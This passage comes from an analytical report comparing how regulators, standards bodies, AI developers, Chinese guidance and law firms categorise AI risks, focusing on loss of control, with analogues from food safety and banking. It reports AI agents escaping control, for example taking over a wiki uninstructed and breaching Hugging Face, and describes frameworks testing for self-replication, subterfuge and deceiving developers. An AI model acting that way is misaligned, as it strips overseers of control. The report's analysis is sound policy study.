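NIST gave misuse much more attention. On the day it released the profile, it also released a draft guide solely about misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). NIST gave three examples of the risks the guide covers: help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and helping "bad actors" carry out malicious activity "in a deceptive and obfuscated manner". The executive order has three very similar examples, except that in the third the model itself uses deception to escape human control.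 NIST seems to have kept the words about deception and changed who deceives whom. That change is natural in a guide to misuse, but NIST did not release a guide to models that deceive on their own initiative alongside it.

### NIST changes course

NIST is now revising the 2023 framework. One reason, according to a notice on the online edition, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention the profile, which remains available through the web page NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. If NIST applied the instruction to the profile too, three of the 12 risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) would probably change, but the entries on weapons and hacking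 would stay as they are.

NIST has also begun to call the whole field of AI "SI", for "super intelligence", including systems already on the market. Its general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017, last modified September 2026), though it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a reader who searches NIST's recent documents for warnings about superintelligence will find ordinary advice about software agents.

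That advice includes NIST's first real treatment of loss of control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set to keep it on task or under human oversight.

This definition is wider than the one in the EU's Code of Practice, under which people must be unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An event can count as a control incident under the American definition even if somebody switches the agent off at once, nobody is injured and there is no outside victim. It can also happen during development or testing. The three agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

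They distinguished misuse from control incidents. If an agent obeys an instruction hidden by an attacker, this is not primarily a control incident, because the agent acted on instructions. An agent that finds and uses, unasked, access that an engineer left open by mistake is a control incident. This preserves the researchers' distinction between misuse and accident more exactly than the EU's rules on serious incidents, which ignore the cause. An operator's carelessness does not take the event out of the category, which partly addresses David Krueger's complaint about negligence.

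However, the practices are voluntary, and they measure an agent against limits its own operator chose, so an operator who sets few limits will have fewer incidents to report. The agencies reduce this problem by also counting "implicit" limits, but someone still has to decide which limits were implied.

In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Malfunction and unintended actions roughly match mistakes and misalignment, the two categories Google DeepMind's researchers had split accidents into.

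### Standards without a list

The two main international standards on AI risk, both from 2023, leave the choice of risks to the user even more than NIST does. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and adapts ISO 31000, a general risk standard for any kind of organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them.

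ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. If the hospital with the emergency triage software follows ISO/IEC 23894, it first names what it wants to protect, such as patients' safety and fair treatment. It identifies what could threaten these, estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, compares the results with limits it has set, and decides what to do about any risk above them. It then monitors the risks and repeats the process.

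If the research categories appear at all, they appear at the second of these steps, as "risk sources". An annex to ISO/IEC 23894 suggests seven kinds: the complexity of the environment, lack of transparency, the level of automation, problems specific to machine learning (such as poor data), faulty hardware, problems in the system's life cycle, and immature technology. None of these is misuse, accident or structural risk. Most of them would help explain an accident. The level of automation is the closest to loss of control, because people have less chance to stop a system that acts without a person's approval. The hospital can add sources to the list or leave them out.

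ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about procedure. A company must assess its risks and separately assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must also compare its safeguards with a reference list and justify any it leaves out. A company that never considered whether a model might resist shutdown could still pass if it had followed and documented its process. By the test for voluntary texts, the standard therefore weakens the loss-of-control category and nearly every other one.

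There is a good argument for this method. A list of frontier risks would be useless to the hospital, and a standard that names today's dangers will soon be out of date. But a reader can learn little from a certificate about which dangers a company examined. Two laboratories could hold the same certificate even if only one had considered whether its models might deceive it.

Safety researchers have adapted to the standards' vocabulary. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) restates the dangers of general-purpose AI as "risk sources" and "risk management measures", in self-contained passages that a committee can insert into a technical standard. It also avoids wording that other people hold the copyright to. The G7's list and the EU's recital 110 suggest that drafters copy whatever text is available, so writing text for them to copy is a sensible strategy.

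ISO also has a quite different idea of safety. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) points to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for drafters of product standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Society's current values determine what is tolerable, and designers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, as under the AI Act. By contrast, a company that follows ISO/IEC 23894 sets its own risk criteria, which may differ from society's.

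### What companies forbid their users to do

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compared government and company policies as of mid-2024. It covered eight government policies (five from China, two from the EU and one from the United States) and 16 policies from nine AI developers, arranged in 13 sets. The researchers read every line by hand rather than with language models, in case the models invented something, and recorded each risk that a policy named. They then grouped similar risks, sorting the 314 specific risks into 45 categories, those into 16 broader ones, and those into four.

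| Top-level group | Categories | Specific risks | A category that few policies name |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 6 | 38 | Unsafe autonomous operation: 6 of 13 sets |
| Content safety | 17 | 79 | Nudity without consent: 1 of 13 |
| Societal | 14 | 52 | Disempowering workers: none |
| Legal and rights | 8 | 145 | Violating specific rights, such as intellectual property: 7 of 13 |

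Of the 314 risks, 132 (42%) come from combining lists. The researchers paired every kind of privacy violation with every kind of sensitive data, which gave 72 risks, and paired discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, which gave 60. The total is therefore less informative than the number of policies that mention each category.

Each of the three security categories (the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems) appeared in more than ten of the 13 sets. Unsafe autonomous operation appeared in six. Even six overstates how far these policies dealt with loss of control, because the category mainly covers people connecting a model to something like an automated control system with no human in charge, which is a different risk from a model escaping its test environment.

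The type of document explains much of this. Companies write usage policies to restrict what customers do, so they can ban writing malware. A ban on models deceiving their developers would be of no use there, and no company would use its terms of service to bar itself from racing its rivals. Researchers who look for AI risks in usage policies will therefore find mostly misuse. The absence of workers from all 13 sets has a similar explanation. The executive order included the principle that AI should not worsen jobs or disrupt the labour force, but a developer that put this in its terms would be telling customers not to use the product for one of the purposes it is sold for.

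*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found government policies less detailed than company policies. EU texts mentioned 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven. Many of the others appeared in recitals or other non-binding passages. The count predates the Code of Practice. The paper also found a core of categories that the EU, the United States and China shared. It gives their number as seven but lists ten, including unsafe autonomous operation, discrimination and unfair market practices.

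China offers the clearest case of company policies leaving out a risk that regulators had named. Its 2023 measures on generative AI list the use of models in automated control systems and critical infrastructure as a key risk. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies covered almost everything in the measures except this use and advice in regulated fields such as medicine. Their disclaimers instead said that users bear "all risks" of the service.

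### What companies promise about their own models

AIR leaves out frontier safety frameworks, another kind of company document, because they guide a company's own decision about releasing a model and do not prohibit any use. In a frontier safety framework, a developer names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, and says what safeguards it will add when a model crosses one. Loss of control appears mostly in these frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

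Singhal compared four of them. They all track misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and they also anticipate trouble from the model itself:

- OpenAI studies whether a model could undermine its safeguards, and whether it could copy itself and keep itself running, "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".
- Google DeepMind considers misaligned models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations".
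- Anthropic recommends that, for models with some capacity for independent action and "subterfuge", developers make a strong argument that catastrophic sabotage will not happen.
- Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and commits to go ahead only if risks are "within acceptable levels".

Google DeepMind's wording is almost identical to the Code of Practice's definition of loss of control. Google has signed the Code, so it had a reason to use the same terms, though both texts may have taken them from somewhere else. Some company policies certainly do draw on law. METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, hosts on its website a safety framework with a key marking the clauses derived from the Code or the AI Act. The framework has a heading on promoting a "healthy risk culture", which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted for organizational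 risk.

The company frameworks keep loss of control as a category, but their commitments on it are weaker than those on weapons. OpenAI treats the undermining of safeguards as a "research category", which in its April 2025 framework meant a danger it was still studying. Biological, chemical and cyber abilities were "tracked" categories, with thresholds that trigger safeguards. Anthropic's strong argument, as Singhal describes it, is a recommendation to the whole industry, which need not commit the company to acting alone.

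Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI could relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks really had changed and saying so publicly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described this kind of competitive pressure in 2019 as a cause of harm, while OpenAI treated it as a circumstance to plan for.

Singhal objects to the whole approach. The frameworks check whether a model stays within limits its developer set, which he thinks makes the model secure without showing that anyone is safe. When a model exceeds those limits, people say it "went rogue" and overlook the staff who chose its training data, ranked its answers and set its thresholds. He is right about who sets the limits, and the same is true of the ISO method and of NIST's control incidents. But he overstates how far the model is "on trial". A framework is a company's promise,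 and in California the state can penalise the company, not the model, for breaking it.

### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, not law. A national standards committee published the first version in September 2024, and version 2.0 followed a year later under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0 divides risks into three groups. Technical risks lie in the models, data and systems. Application risks come from how people use them, and include cyberattacks, false content and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Derivative risks follow from AI's wider effects on society, the environment and ethics.

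This scheme looks like the international safety report's malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks in a different order, and the two agree on most harms. They differ on loss of control, which Bengio and his colleagues call a malfunction. The Chinese drafters put it among the derivative risks, near the effects on jobs and ethics, and describe it more vividly. Singhal, who thinks China's framework goes further than the Western texts, quotes its warning that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". Version 2.0 of the framework also made preventing loss of control one of its general principles.

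There are signs of common sources. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "issues of control", and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was on the advisory panel for Bengio's interim report. The first version of the framework, published four months after that report, warned of AI that acquires outside resources and copies itself. Testers had looked for both abilities in GPT-4 in 2023. The pairing is specific enough to suggest a common source, though two groups could arrive at self-copying independently.

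Other parts have Chinese origins. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* shows that a Chinese regulation on research ethics required special review for "highly autonomous" decision systems that could endanger safety or health. The government published it in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. That may be why the later framework treats loss of control partly as a question of ethics. Chinese rules also name risks that no Western text includes, especially risks to social order and state authority. *AIR 2024* says that enforcing the rules on some of these risks amounts to censorship.

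Chinese officials most likely had their own concern about autonomous systems and took the picture of a self-copying, power-seeking AI from the international discussion. Nobody has found a shared error like the missing comma that would prove copying.

### One escape, four texts

The differences are easier to see in a single case, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over without instructions.

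| Text | Does the wiki case count as loss of control? | What should the company do? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026 | Yes, as a control incident | Contain the agents, keep the evidence, notify the government (all voluntary) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The standard does not say; it depends on the company's own risk assessment | Correct the failure if it breached the company's own system |
| OpenAI's framework | Probably, if the agents got around safeguards | Study it; no fixed threshold applies |
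| China's framework 2.0 | At most as an early sign, since the warning is about future systems | Follow general guidance on human control |

NIST's definition is the most useful to an engineer during an incident, because it depends on what the agents did rather than what they might become. NIST could also have written it with this kind of case in mind, since it published the definition only months after the first escapes became public.

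The order changes if people lose control gradually because thousands of companies hand their decisions to AI agents that follow instructions. No agent has done anything uninstructed, so NIST has no incident to record and OpenAI's framework has no safeguard to protect. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 might notice its own dependence when it considers its level of automation, but it would have no reason to count how many other companies are also dependent. The Chinese framework does have a group of derivative risks where such a case could fit.

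## What do law firms and compliance advisers tell clients about these risks?

Law firms mostly tell clients what a new AI rule requires, when it applies and what a breach could cost. They write far less about the dangers the rule is meant to address. Only one of 11 client alerts on the EU's Code of Practice names all four risks that every signatory must assess.

Those 11 are among 23 alerts by 16 firms. The other 12 concern the White House commitments of July 2023 and the signing of California's SB 53 in September 2025. The sample is small and not random, so the counts are only illustrative.

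| Event | Alerts | How many name each risk | How many cover duties, dates and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 5 | Biological risk 5; cyber risk 5; bias 5; control of physical systems 0; self-replication 0 | All eight commitments 5 |
| Code of Practice | 11 | CBRN 2; loss of control 2; cyber offence 1; harmful manipulation 1 | At least one key date 11; copyright rules 10; fines 5 |
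| SB 53 | 7 | Weapons 5; hacking 5; loss of control 7 | Maximum penalty 7; 15-day limit for reporting incidents 6 |

(The figure for cyber offence leaves out alerts that mention cybersecurity only as something to protect or a breach to report.)

Most of the lawyers who named a risk did so in a clause or a sentence. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is unusual in giving catastrophic risk its own section, though that section is less than a tenth of the alert. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) analyses the Code in well over 2,000 words without naming any of the four risks.

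### The White House commitments

The companies' 2023 promise to red-team their models had a headline, with a list of five areas of risk underneath. Three law firms repeated the headline, which covers testing for "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns": WilmerHale in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), Davis Wright Tremaine in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* and Morrison Foerster in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* (2023).

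The other two alerts, Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) and Hogan Lovells' *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks* (2023), refer to biosecurity and cybersecurity but do not use the word "misuse". Biosecurity and cybersecurity are the two examples in a White House fact sheet that WilmerHale quotes. None of the five firms mentions chemical or radiological weapons, the control of physical systems or self-replication.

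At least two of the firms had clearly read the details. Davis Wright Tremaine explained that the default voices of AI assistants need no watermark, and WilmerHale quoted the passage on "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws. WilmerHale's alert left out testing for self-replication. That is understandable, because a company's lawyers may have to help set up a prize scheme, while engineers would do the testing. But a client who read only the alert would not learn that the companies had promised to test whether models can copy themselves.

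### The Code of Practice

Bristows' *EU AI Act* (2025) is the only alert that lists all four of the Code's risks. It does so in a single sentence and introduces them with "such as", so they sound like examples a company might pick from.

Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) names two of the four risks listed in the Code's appendix: chemical or biological weapons and loss of control. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a short note for technology lawyers, names the same two in almost the same words. Both probably took them from the European Commission's publicity for the Code rather than from the appendix.

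BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions a model's "ability to evade human oversight", misalignment with human intent and discriminatory bias. These come from the list of possible sources of risk in the Code's appendix. The alert gives a client some idea of what might go wrong with a model, but it leaves out the four risks that the appendix requires companies to consider.

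Two other alerts, Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) and AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), go through all ten commitments in the Safety and Security chapter. Covington summarises the second commitment as "Identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model". A reader could reasonably conclude that each company decides which risks to examine. That is wrong for the four specified risks, so omitting them affects the legal advice as well as the background.

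Three of the 11 alerts mention the Code's call for a "healthy risk culture", while at most two name any given one of the four risks. The phrase probably reached clients because it appears in the text of a commitment. None of the 23 alerts describes competition between developers as a risk, but the official texts hardly do so either.

The list of four was not hard to find. ALLAI, which is not a law firm, listed all four in its August 2025 analysis and cited the part of the appendix that contains them.

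### SB 53

The lawyers covered SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk much better. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces it almost word for word, including the exclusions. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) does too, though it treats the definition as a side note to the duty to publish a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *At the Frontier* (2025) gives the thresholds and the three kinds of conduct but leaves out the exclusions. Its definition appears in a glossary after the duties, penalties and practical advice.

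Time pressure does not explain why firms covered the two laws differently. Mayer Brown and Morrison Foerster published SB 53's thresholds and listed conduct two days after the governor signed it. Latham & Watkins published its article on the Code eight weeks after the Code came out and named none of the four risks. The following month, it covered all three kinds of conduct in SB 53.

The list's position in the official text explains this better. SB 53 puts the weapons, the unsupervised crimes and the evasion of control in its definition of "catastrophic risk", a term on which almost every duty in the law depends, and lawyers habitually look up definitions. The Code puts its four risks at the end of an appendix, and its commitments use only the general phrase "systemic risk". Several firms explained that phrase by quoting the AI Act. For example, *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose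 AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives the legal definition in a footnote.

All seven alerts on SB 53 mention loss or evasion of control, but none gives an example. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) comes closest to the research categories by quoting the law's findings on "malicious uses and malfunctions", but does not define catastrophic risk. Only Goodwin tells readers that the law does not focus on the familiar concerns of bias, misinformation and privacy.

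The escapes of 2026 gave lawyers real cases to work with, but in public they disagreed about the scope of the AI Act and the powers of the AI Office. A lawyer can discuss both without explaining how a company loses control of a model.

### What paraphrase does to a risk

The alerts contain examples of all five outcomes. An alert imposes no duties, so "weakened" here means that it presents a required risk as optional.

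| Outcome | Official text | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | SB 53's three kinds of conduct | Mayer Brown lists all three, with the casualty and damage thresholds |
| Narrowed | Five areas for red-teaming | Jones Day describes the testing as a guard against risks "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity" |
| Weakened | Four risks that every signatory must assess | Bristows introduces them with "such as" |
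| Reinterpreted | Red-teaming for "misuse" | A note on JD Supra has testing against "unintended use" |
| Dropped | Self-replication | Absent from all five alerts |

JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* (2023), another note on the White House commitments, changes the meaning by using the phrase "unintended use". The phrase doesn't require any wish to do harm, so it covers a recruiter who rejects applicants without reading their applications. The writer was probably just looking for another word, but the result happens to be close to the product-safety idea of misuse in the EU's AI Act.

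Some paraphrases made a category wider. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) explains catastrophic risks as "certain risks" that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The word "certain" replaces the statute's list of conduct. A client would think that SB 53 covered a gas leak that killed 60 people because of a model's error, which it does not.

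Law firm summaries also broaden the set of incidents that developers must report. SB 53 makes loss of control a ground for reporting only if it causes death or bodily injury. Jones Day lists "model control loss" without that condition. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) goes further and includes behaviour that "materially risks" a loss of control. OpenAI would plainly have had to report the Hugging Face breach under either firm's wording, but it is doubtful that it would have had to under the statute's.

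Davis Wright Tremaine made the opposite mistake. The firm's alert listed three of the four kinds of incident and left out the one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. That is the only kind that doesn't require someone to have been harmed, so a developer that relied on the alert might think it never had to report a near miss. This is the more serious of the two errors because failing to report can bring a penalty, while overreporting creates some extra paperwork.

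The alerts don't show that the firms misunderstood the law. They are partly marketing, and Goodwin notes that its piece "may be considered advertising". Most also carry a warning not to treat them as legal advice. A frontier developer that pays for advice on SB 53 will presumably get the whole definition, but the alerts are evidence of what a wider business audience reads.

### Promises, contracts and insurance

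A risk category can also gain legal force outside the law that defines it. The White House commitments were voluntary and had no enforcement mechanism, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned that companies that broke their public promises might face action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On that view, a promise to test for misuse could bind a company much as a claim on a product label does.

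Mayer Brown notes that SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk therefore affects liability, because a company's claim that its model poses no such risk may be true under that definition even if the model is dangerous in other ways.

Securities law gives companies a different reason to write about risk. An American company that offers shares to the public must describe the main risks to the investment. An escaped model belongs on that list if it could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Because the disclosure protects investors, harm to other people counts only to the extent that it costs the company money. A race between developers could also appear there, but as a threat to market share, nearly the reverse of what worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

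Businesses that build no models encounter the risk categories through contracts. Jones Day suggests that companies using frontier models review their suppliers' safety frameworks and transparency reports, and perhaps require them by contract. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) gives similar advice about the Code, under which signatories must answer a customer's request for technical information within 14 days. This advice is useful, but a client such as a hospital needs to know what to look for in these documents. A client who has read only the Jones Day summary could check whether a framework mentions 50 casualties, but would have little reason to check how it covers weapons or unsupervised attacks.

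Insurance policies can divide the same harms in another way. Liability policies commonly exclude injury that the policyholder expected or intended. This resembles the researchers' distinction between misuse and accident, but only the policyholder's intention counts, and a company whose model is misused by a criminal did not intend the harm. An exclusion for every claim arising from AI would remove that distinction. A fraudster's deepfake, a wrong diagnosis and an escaped agent would all be uninsured, so preventing one of them in particular would not reduce what the company pays for insurance.

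### How advisers can change a law

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes how organisations come to shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them. Her evidence was from employment law, where the process runs roughly as follows. A legislature passes a broad rule, such as a ban on discrimination. Employers don't know exactly what it requires, so their lawyers and personnel managers devise procedures that look like compliance. As these procedures become normal, judges start to treat them as signs that an employer has obeyed the law, whether or not they work.

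In *Professional Construction of Law*, an early study of how advisers describe legal risk, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) examined a new legal theory that let employees sue, in limited circumstances, if their employer fired them without good cause. They used published cases in six states to estimate the real threat to employers, then compared it with the threat described in personnel and law journals. They found a "striking disparity", with the professionals inflating the threat. The study suggests that the professionals' account of the law may strongly affect how employers respond.

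The design is imperfect because published cases leave out claims that employers settled quietly, and because fear of a lawsuit can be expensive even if few employees win. But the comparison is still good because it checks what advisers wrote against something other than their own opinion.

*When Organizations Rule*, a later study that Edelman co-wrote, traced the process in the courts using a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. When an employer had structures such as grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, lawyers and judges tended to infer from their mere presence that the employer did not discriminate. This deference grew over time. It was most likely when the people suing had little clout, and when the legal theory required a judge to rule on features of the organisation that nobody could directly observe.

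Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used a representative sample of judicial opinions to study how such deference affects case outcomes. They offer this deference as one explanation for employers' advantage over employees in federal discrimination suits. An anti-harassment policy can be evidence that an employer takes harassment seriously. The objection is to judges who accept the policy without asking whether anyone follows it.

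### Do the alerts fit?

A simpler explanation is that lawyers summarise what binds their clients, and hardly any of their clients build frontier models. Most of what the alerts include and omit fits this explanation. Ten of the 11 firms explained the Code's copyright rules, which apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety chapter applies to very few. Mishcon de Reya has an early section called "Are we in scope?", which soon turns to businesses that only use the models. Kappes (2025) wrote *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* for readers interested in employment law, so the headline presents SB 53 as a law about whistleblowers.

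The few companies that must assess the four risks don't need public alerts. Some of them employed the researchers who first proposed testing for dangerous capabilities.

But relevance to clients cannot be the only explanation. If the safety chapter matters to so few readers, a firm could have covered it in a paragraph. Instead, alerts from Paul, Weiss and Latham & Watkins, and A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the General-Purpose AI* (2025), describe the chapter's frameworks, reports and deadlines at length, and together name only two of the risks these are meant to address. The lawyers were more interested in the process than in the risks. The alerts resemble the employment cases in this way, since there too a procedure came to stand in for the result it was supposed to produce.

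Evidence that advisers inflate the threat is weaker. Latham & Watkins calls SB 53's penalties "steep" and says a single violation is subject to a seven-figure fine. Under the law, the fine depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The firm also advises developers below the thresholds to start building compliance programmes early. *GPAI with Systemic Risks* (Sobande, 2025), an update from a compliance consultancy, notes that the EU requirements also apply when a model is part of an AI system. This is correct, but a hospital that bought such a system could easily mistake the duty for its own.

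Other alerts play down the threat. WilmerHale pointed out that few companies had disclosed training a model above California's threshold, and Latham & Watkins said that "only a few, very powerful" models belonged to the EU category. When lawyers exaggerated, they exaggerated the chance of a fine and seldom made the technology itself sound frightening. A proper test of whether they exaggerated that chance would need a body of decided cases, which Edelman and her co-authors had in 1992 but which the AI laws are too new to have produced.

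Legal endogeneity fits best at a later stage, when a company writes the framework that SB 53 requires. The law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", without specifying which standards to use, so part of its content will come from the industry by design. Paul, Weiss suggested that the European Commission may similarly hope for a "market-led consensus" on what safety frameworks should contain.

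WilmerHale expected Californian companies to look, at least at first, to NIST's generative AI profile and ISO/IEC 42001. The profile has no entry for loss of control, and the ISO standard leaves each organisation to decide whether to consider it. Evading control is one of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If a company built its catastrophic risk framework from these two documents alone, neither would require it to consider that kind of conduct.

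The largest developers are unlikely to do this, because their own frameworks already cover loss of control, but a newer company that has just crossed the threshold might. Its framework would cite respected standards, which a hurried regulator could take as a sign of diligence.

Courts may eventually face the same temptation. Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that regulators and courts will use the Code as a reference for judging compliance, and Latham & Watkins tells providers that thorough documentation under the Code may help them defend claims for damages. Judges in the employment cases deferred most when they had to rule on something they could not observe. Even a model's developers find it very hard to observe whether it would evade them. A judge who cannot test the model can still read the company's framework, but will need expert help to tell whether it is good or only looks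 good.

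## Did expert risk categories change in the same way in other fields?

The pattern was only partly the same in other fields. In food safety, banking, biosecurity and climate finance, experts' ideas about risk also became lists and written procedures once regulators adopted them. But adoption did not always weaken the ideas. Banking regulators made banks hold capital against a neglected category of risk. American officials took a list of biological experiments that deserved review and used it to decide which research the government will refuse to fund.

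### Food safety

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) began in the 1960s, when the food company Pillsbury worked with NASA and a US Army laboratory on meals for astronauts. Food poisoning in orbit could have killed a crew. Testing the finished food gave little protection, because a test uses up the sample and shows little about the other meals. The engineers instead went through the production process, asked what could go wrong at each step, and looked for the steps where they could prevent it. In a soup cannery, one hazard is the bacterium that causes botulism, and the critical control point is the cooking.

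Pillsbury presented the method publicly in 1971 with three principles: analyse the hazards, identify the critical control points and monitor them. In 1993 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body created by two United Nations agencies, adopted a version with seven principles. The cannery now also had to set a limit such as a minimum temperature, plan what to do with a batch that missed it, check that the whole system worked, and keep records. The United States made HACCP compulsory for seafood in 1995 and for meat and poultry in 1996. Since 2006 EU law has required nearly every food business beyond the farm to use procedures based on HACCP. Weltagrarbericht's *North America and Europe (NAE) Report* calls HACCP the most widespread food safety standard.

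In *Standardising through concepts*, the sociologist David Demortain (2007) credits scientific experts with this spread. They turned the practices of particular factories into a universal concept and built tools that let other people apply it. AI researchers who write ready-made passages on "risk sources" for standards committees are attempting something similar, but ready-made text may not be enough. In *The Many Meanings of ‘Standard’*, a later paper on the international standard for analysing food risks, Demortain (2010) argued that experts with a finished model still need someone to bridge the different regulatory languages of the people who will use it.

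Trade also helped spread formal scientific risk management. Jessica Epstein's *Scientizing Food Safety* examines India, which first resisted it but then quickly gave way because access to importers in rich countries had come to depend on it.

HACCP kept its meaning better than most AI categories have, probably because its users can measure the cause of the harm. Food scientists know that about three minutes at 121°C destroys the spores that cause botulism, so a temperature log is direct evidence about the hazard. HACCP still lost some of its original meaning. In practice it deals with unintentional contamination, and the United States wrote a separate rule on deliberate contamination in 2016. EU law also lets a business rely on good hygiene if it cannot identify any critical control points, which is sensible for a sandwich shop but leaves little of the original engineering method.

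### Banking

Operational risk has a much less orderly history. Bankers used to recognize two main risks, credit risk (borrowers failing to repay) and market risk (prices moving against the bank). Operational risk was whatever remained, including fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and misdirected payments. Michael Power's *The Invention of Operational Risk* (2003) traces how this leftover became a regulated category. He looked at the annual reports of ten large banks in five countries and found only two that mentioned operational risk before 1998.

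The change came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose standards national regulators put into effect. Its second set of capital rules, Basel 2, required banks to hold capital to absorb losses from operational risk as well. The committee defined operational risk as the risk of loss from outside events or from failures of processes, people or systems. It excluded bad strategy and damage to a bank's reputation. The final rules of 2004 sorted the losses into seven types: internal fraud, external fraud, employment practices and workplace safety, dealings with clients, damage to physical assets, system failures, and errors in carrying out transactions.

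Power argues that regulators were already rethinking their rules when the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings, a British bank, in 1995, and that once they had made operational risk a separate category, people could retell the collapse as an example of it. Loss of control in AI has a similar history. The Code of Practice defined the risk a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and observers then had to ask whether the definition fitted the incident.

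Power, drawing on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, also suggests that the definition depends on whom it makes sense to blame. If a bank is uncompetitive, it can't sensibly blame its head of information security, so strategy stays outside the category. This may help to explain why competition between developers is missing from the lists of risks that AI companies have to assess. A company's safety staff can test a model, but nobody could reasonably blame them for a rival's launch date.

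Banks then had to quantify operational risk. They had the least data on ruinous frauds, which mattered most but were rare, and records of losses often do not show the cause. Power found some evidence that banks were building their databases from smaller and more frequent losses, partly because they could model those. Rogue traders had made the category well known, but in daily practice it came to be more about card fraud, fines and processing errors. Departments also had a reason to hide near misses if reporting them would raise their own capital charge. In 2017 the Basel Committee replaced banks' own models of operational risk with a standard formula.

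Operational risk still gained force as it entered the rules, whereas structural risk in AI lost force, although both were awkward leftover categories. Internal auditors and lawyers gained standing inside banks by presenting their work as operational risk management, so their careers depended on the category. The economist Charles Goodhart, whom Power quotes, suspected another motive and called the new emphasis partly a "smokescreen" for requiring extra capital to make up for reductions elsewhere in the rules. Structural risk has no such profession inside AI companies, and no regulator needs it to reach a target.

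Acharyya found that the Basel 2 definition of operational risk, which was written for banks, did not suit insurers' business, and that operational risk in this sense was unlikely to be a significant cause of insurers' failure.

### Biosecurity

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, is about how to stop terrorists or hostile states from misusing legitimate biology. The committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that experts should review before scientists carried them out, or at least before they published the full details. It offered the seven as illustrations and expected that others would have to widen the list over time.

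The list has lasted well. The table compares it with the outcomes in the current American policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Fink report: experiments that would | 2026 policy: research that would |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or the effect of an immunisation |
| Make a microbe resist antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Make it resist treatment or evade detection |
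| Help a microbe evade detection | Merged with the entry above |
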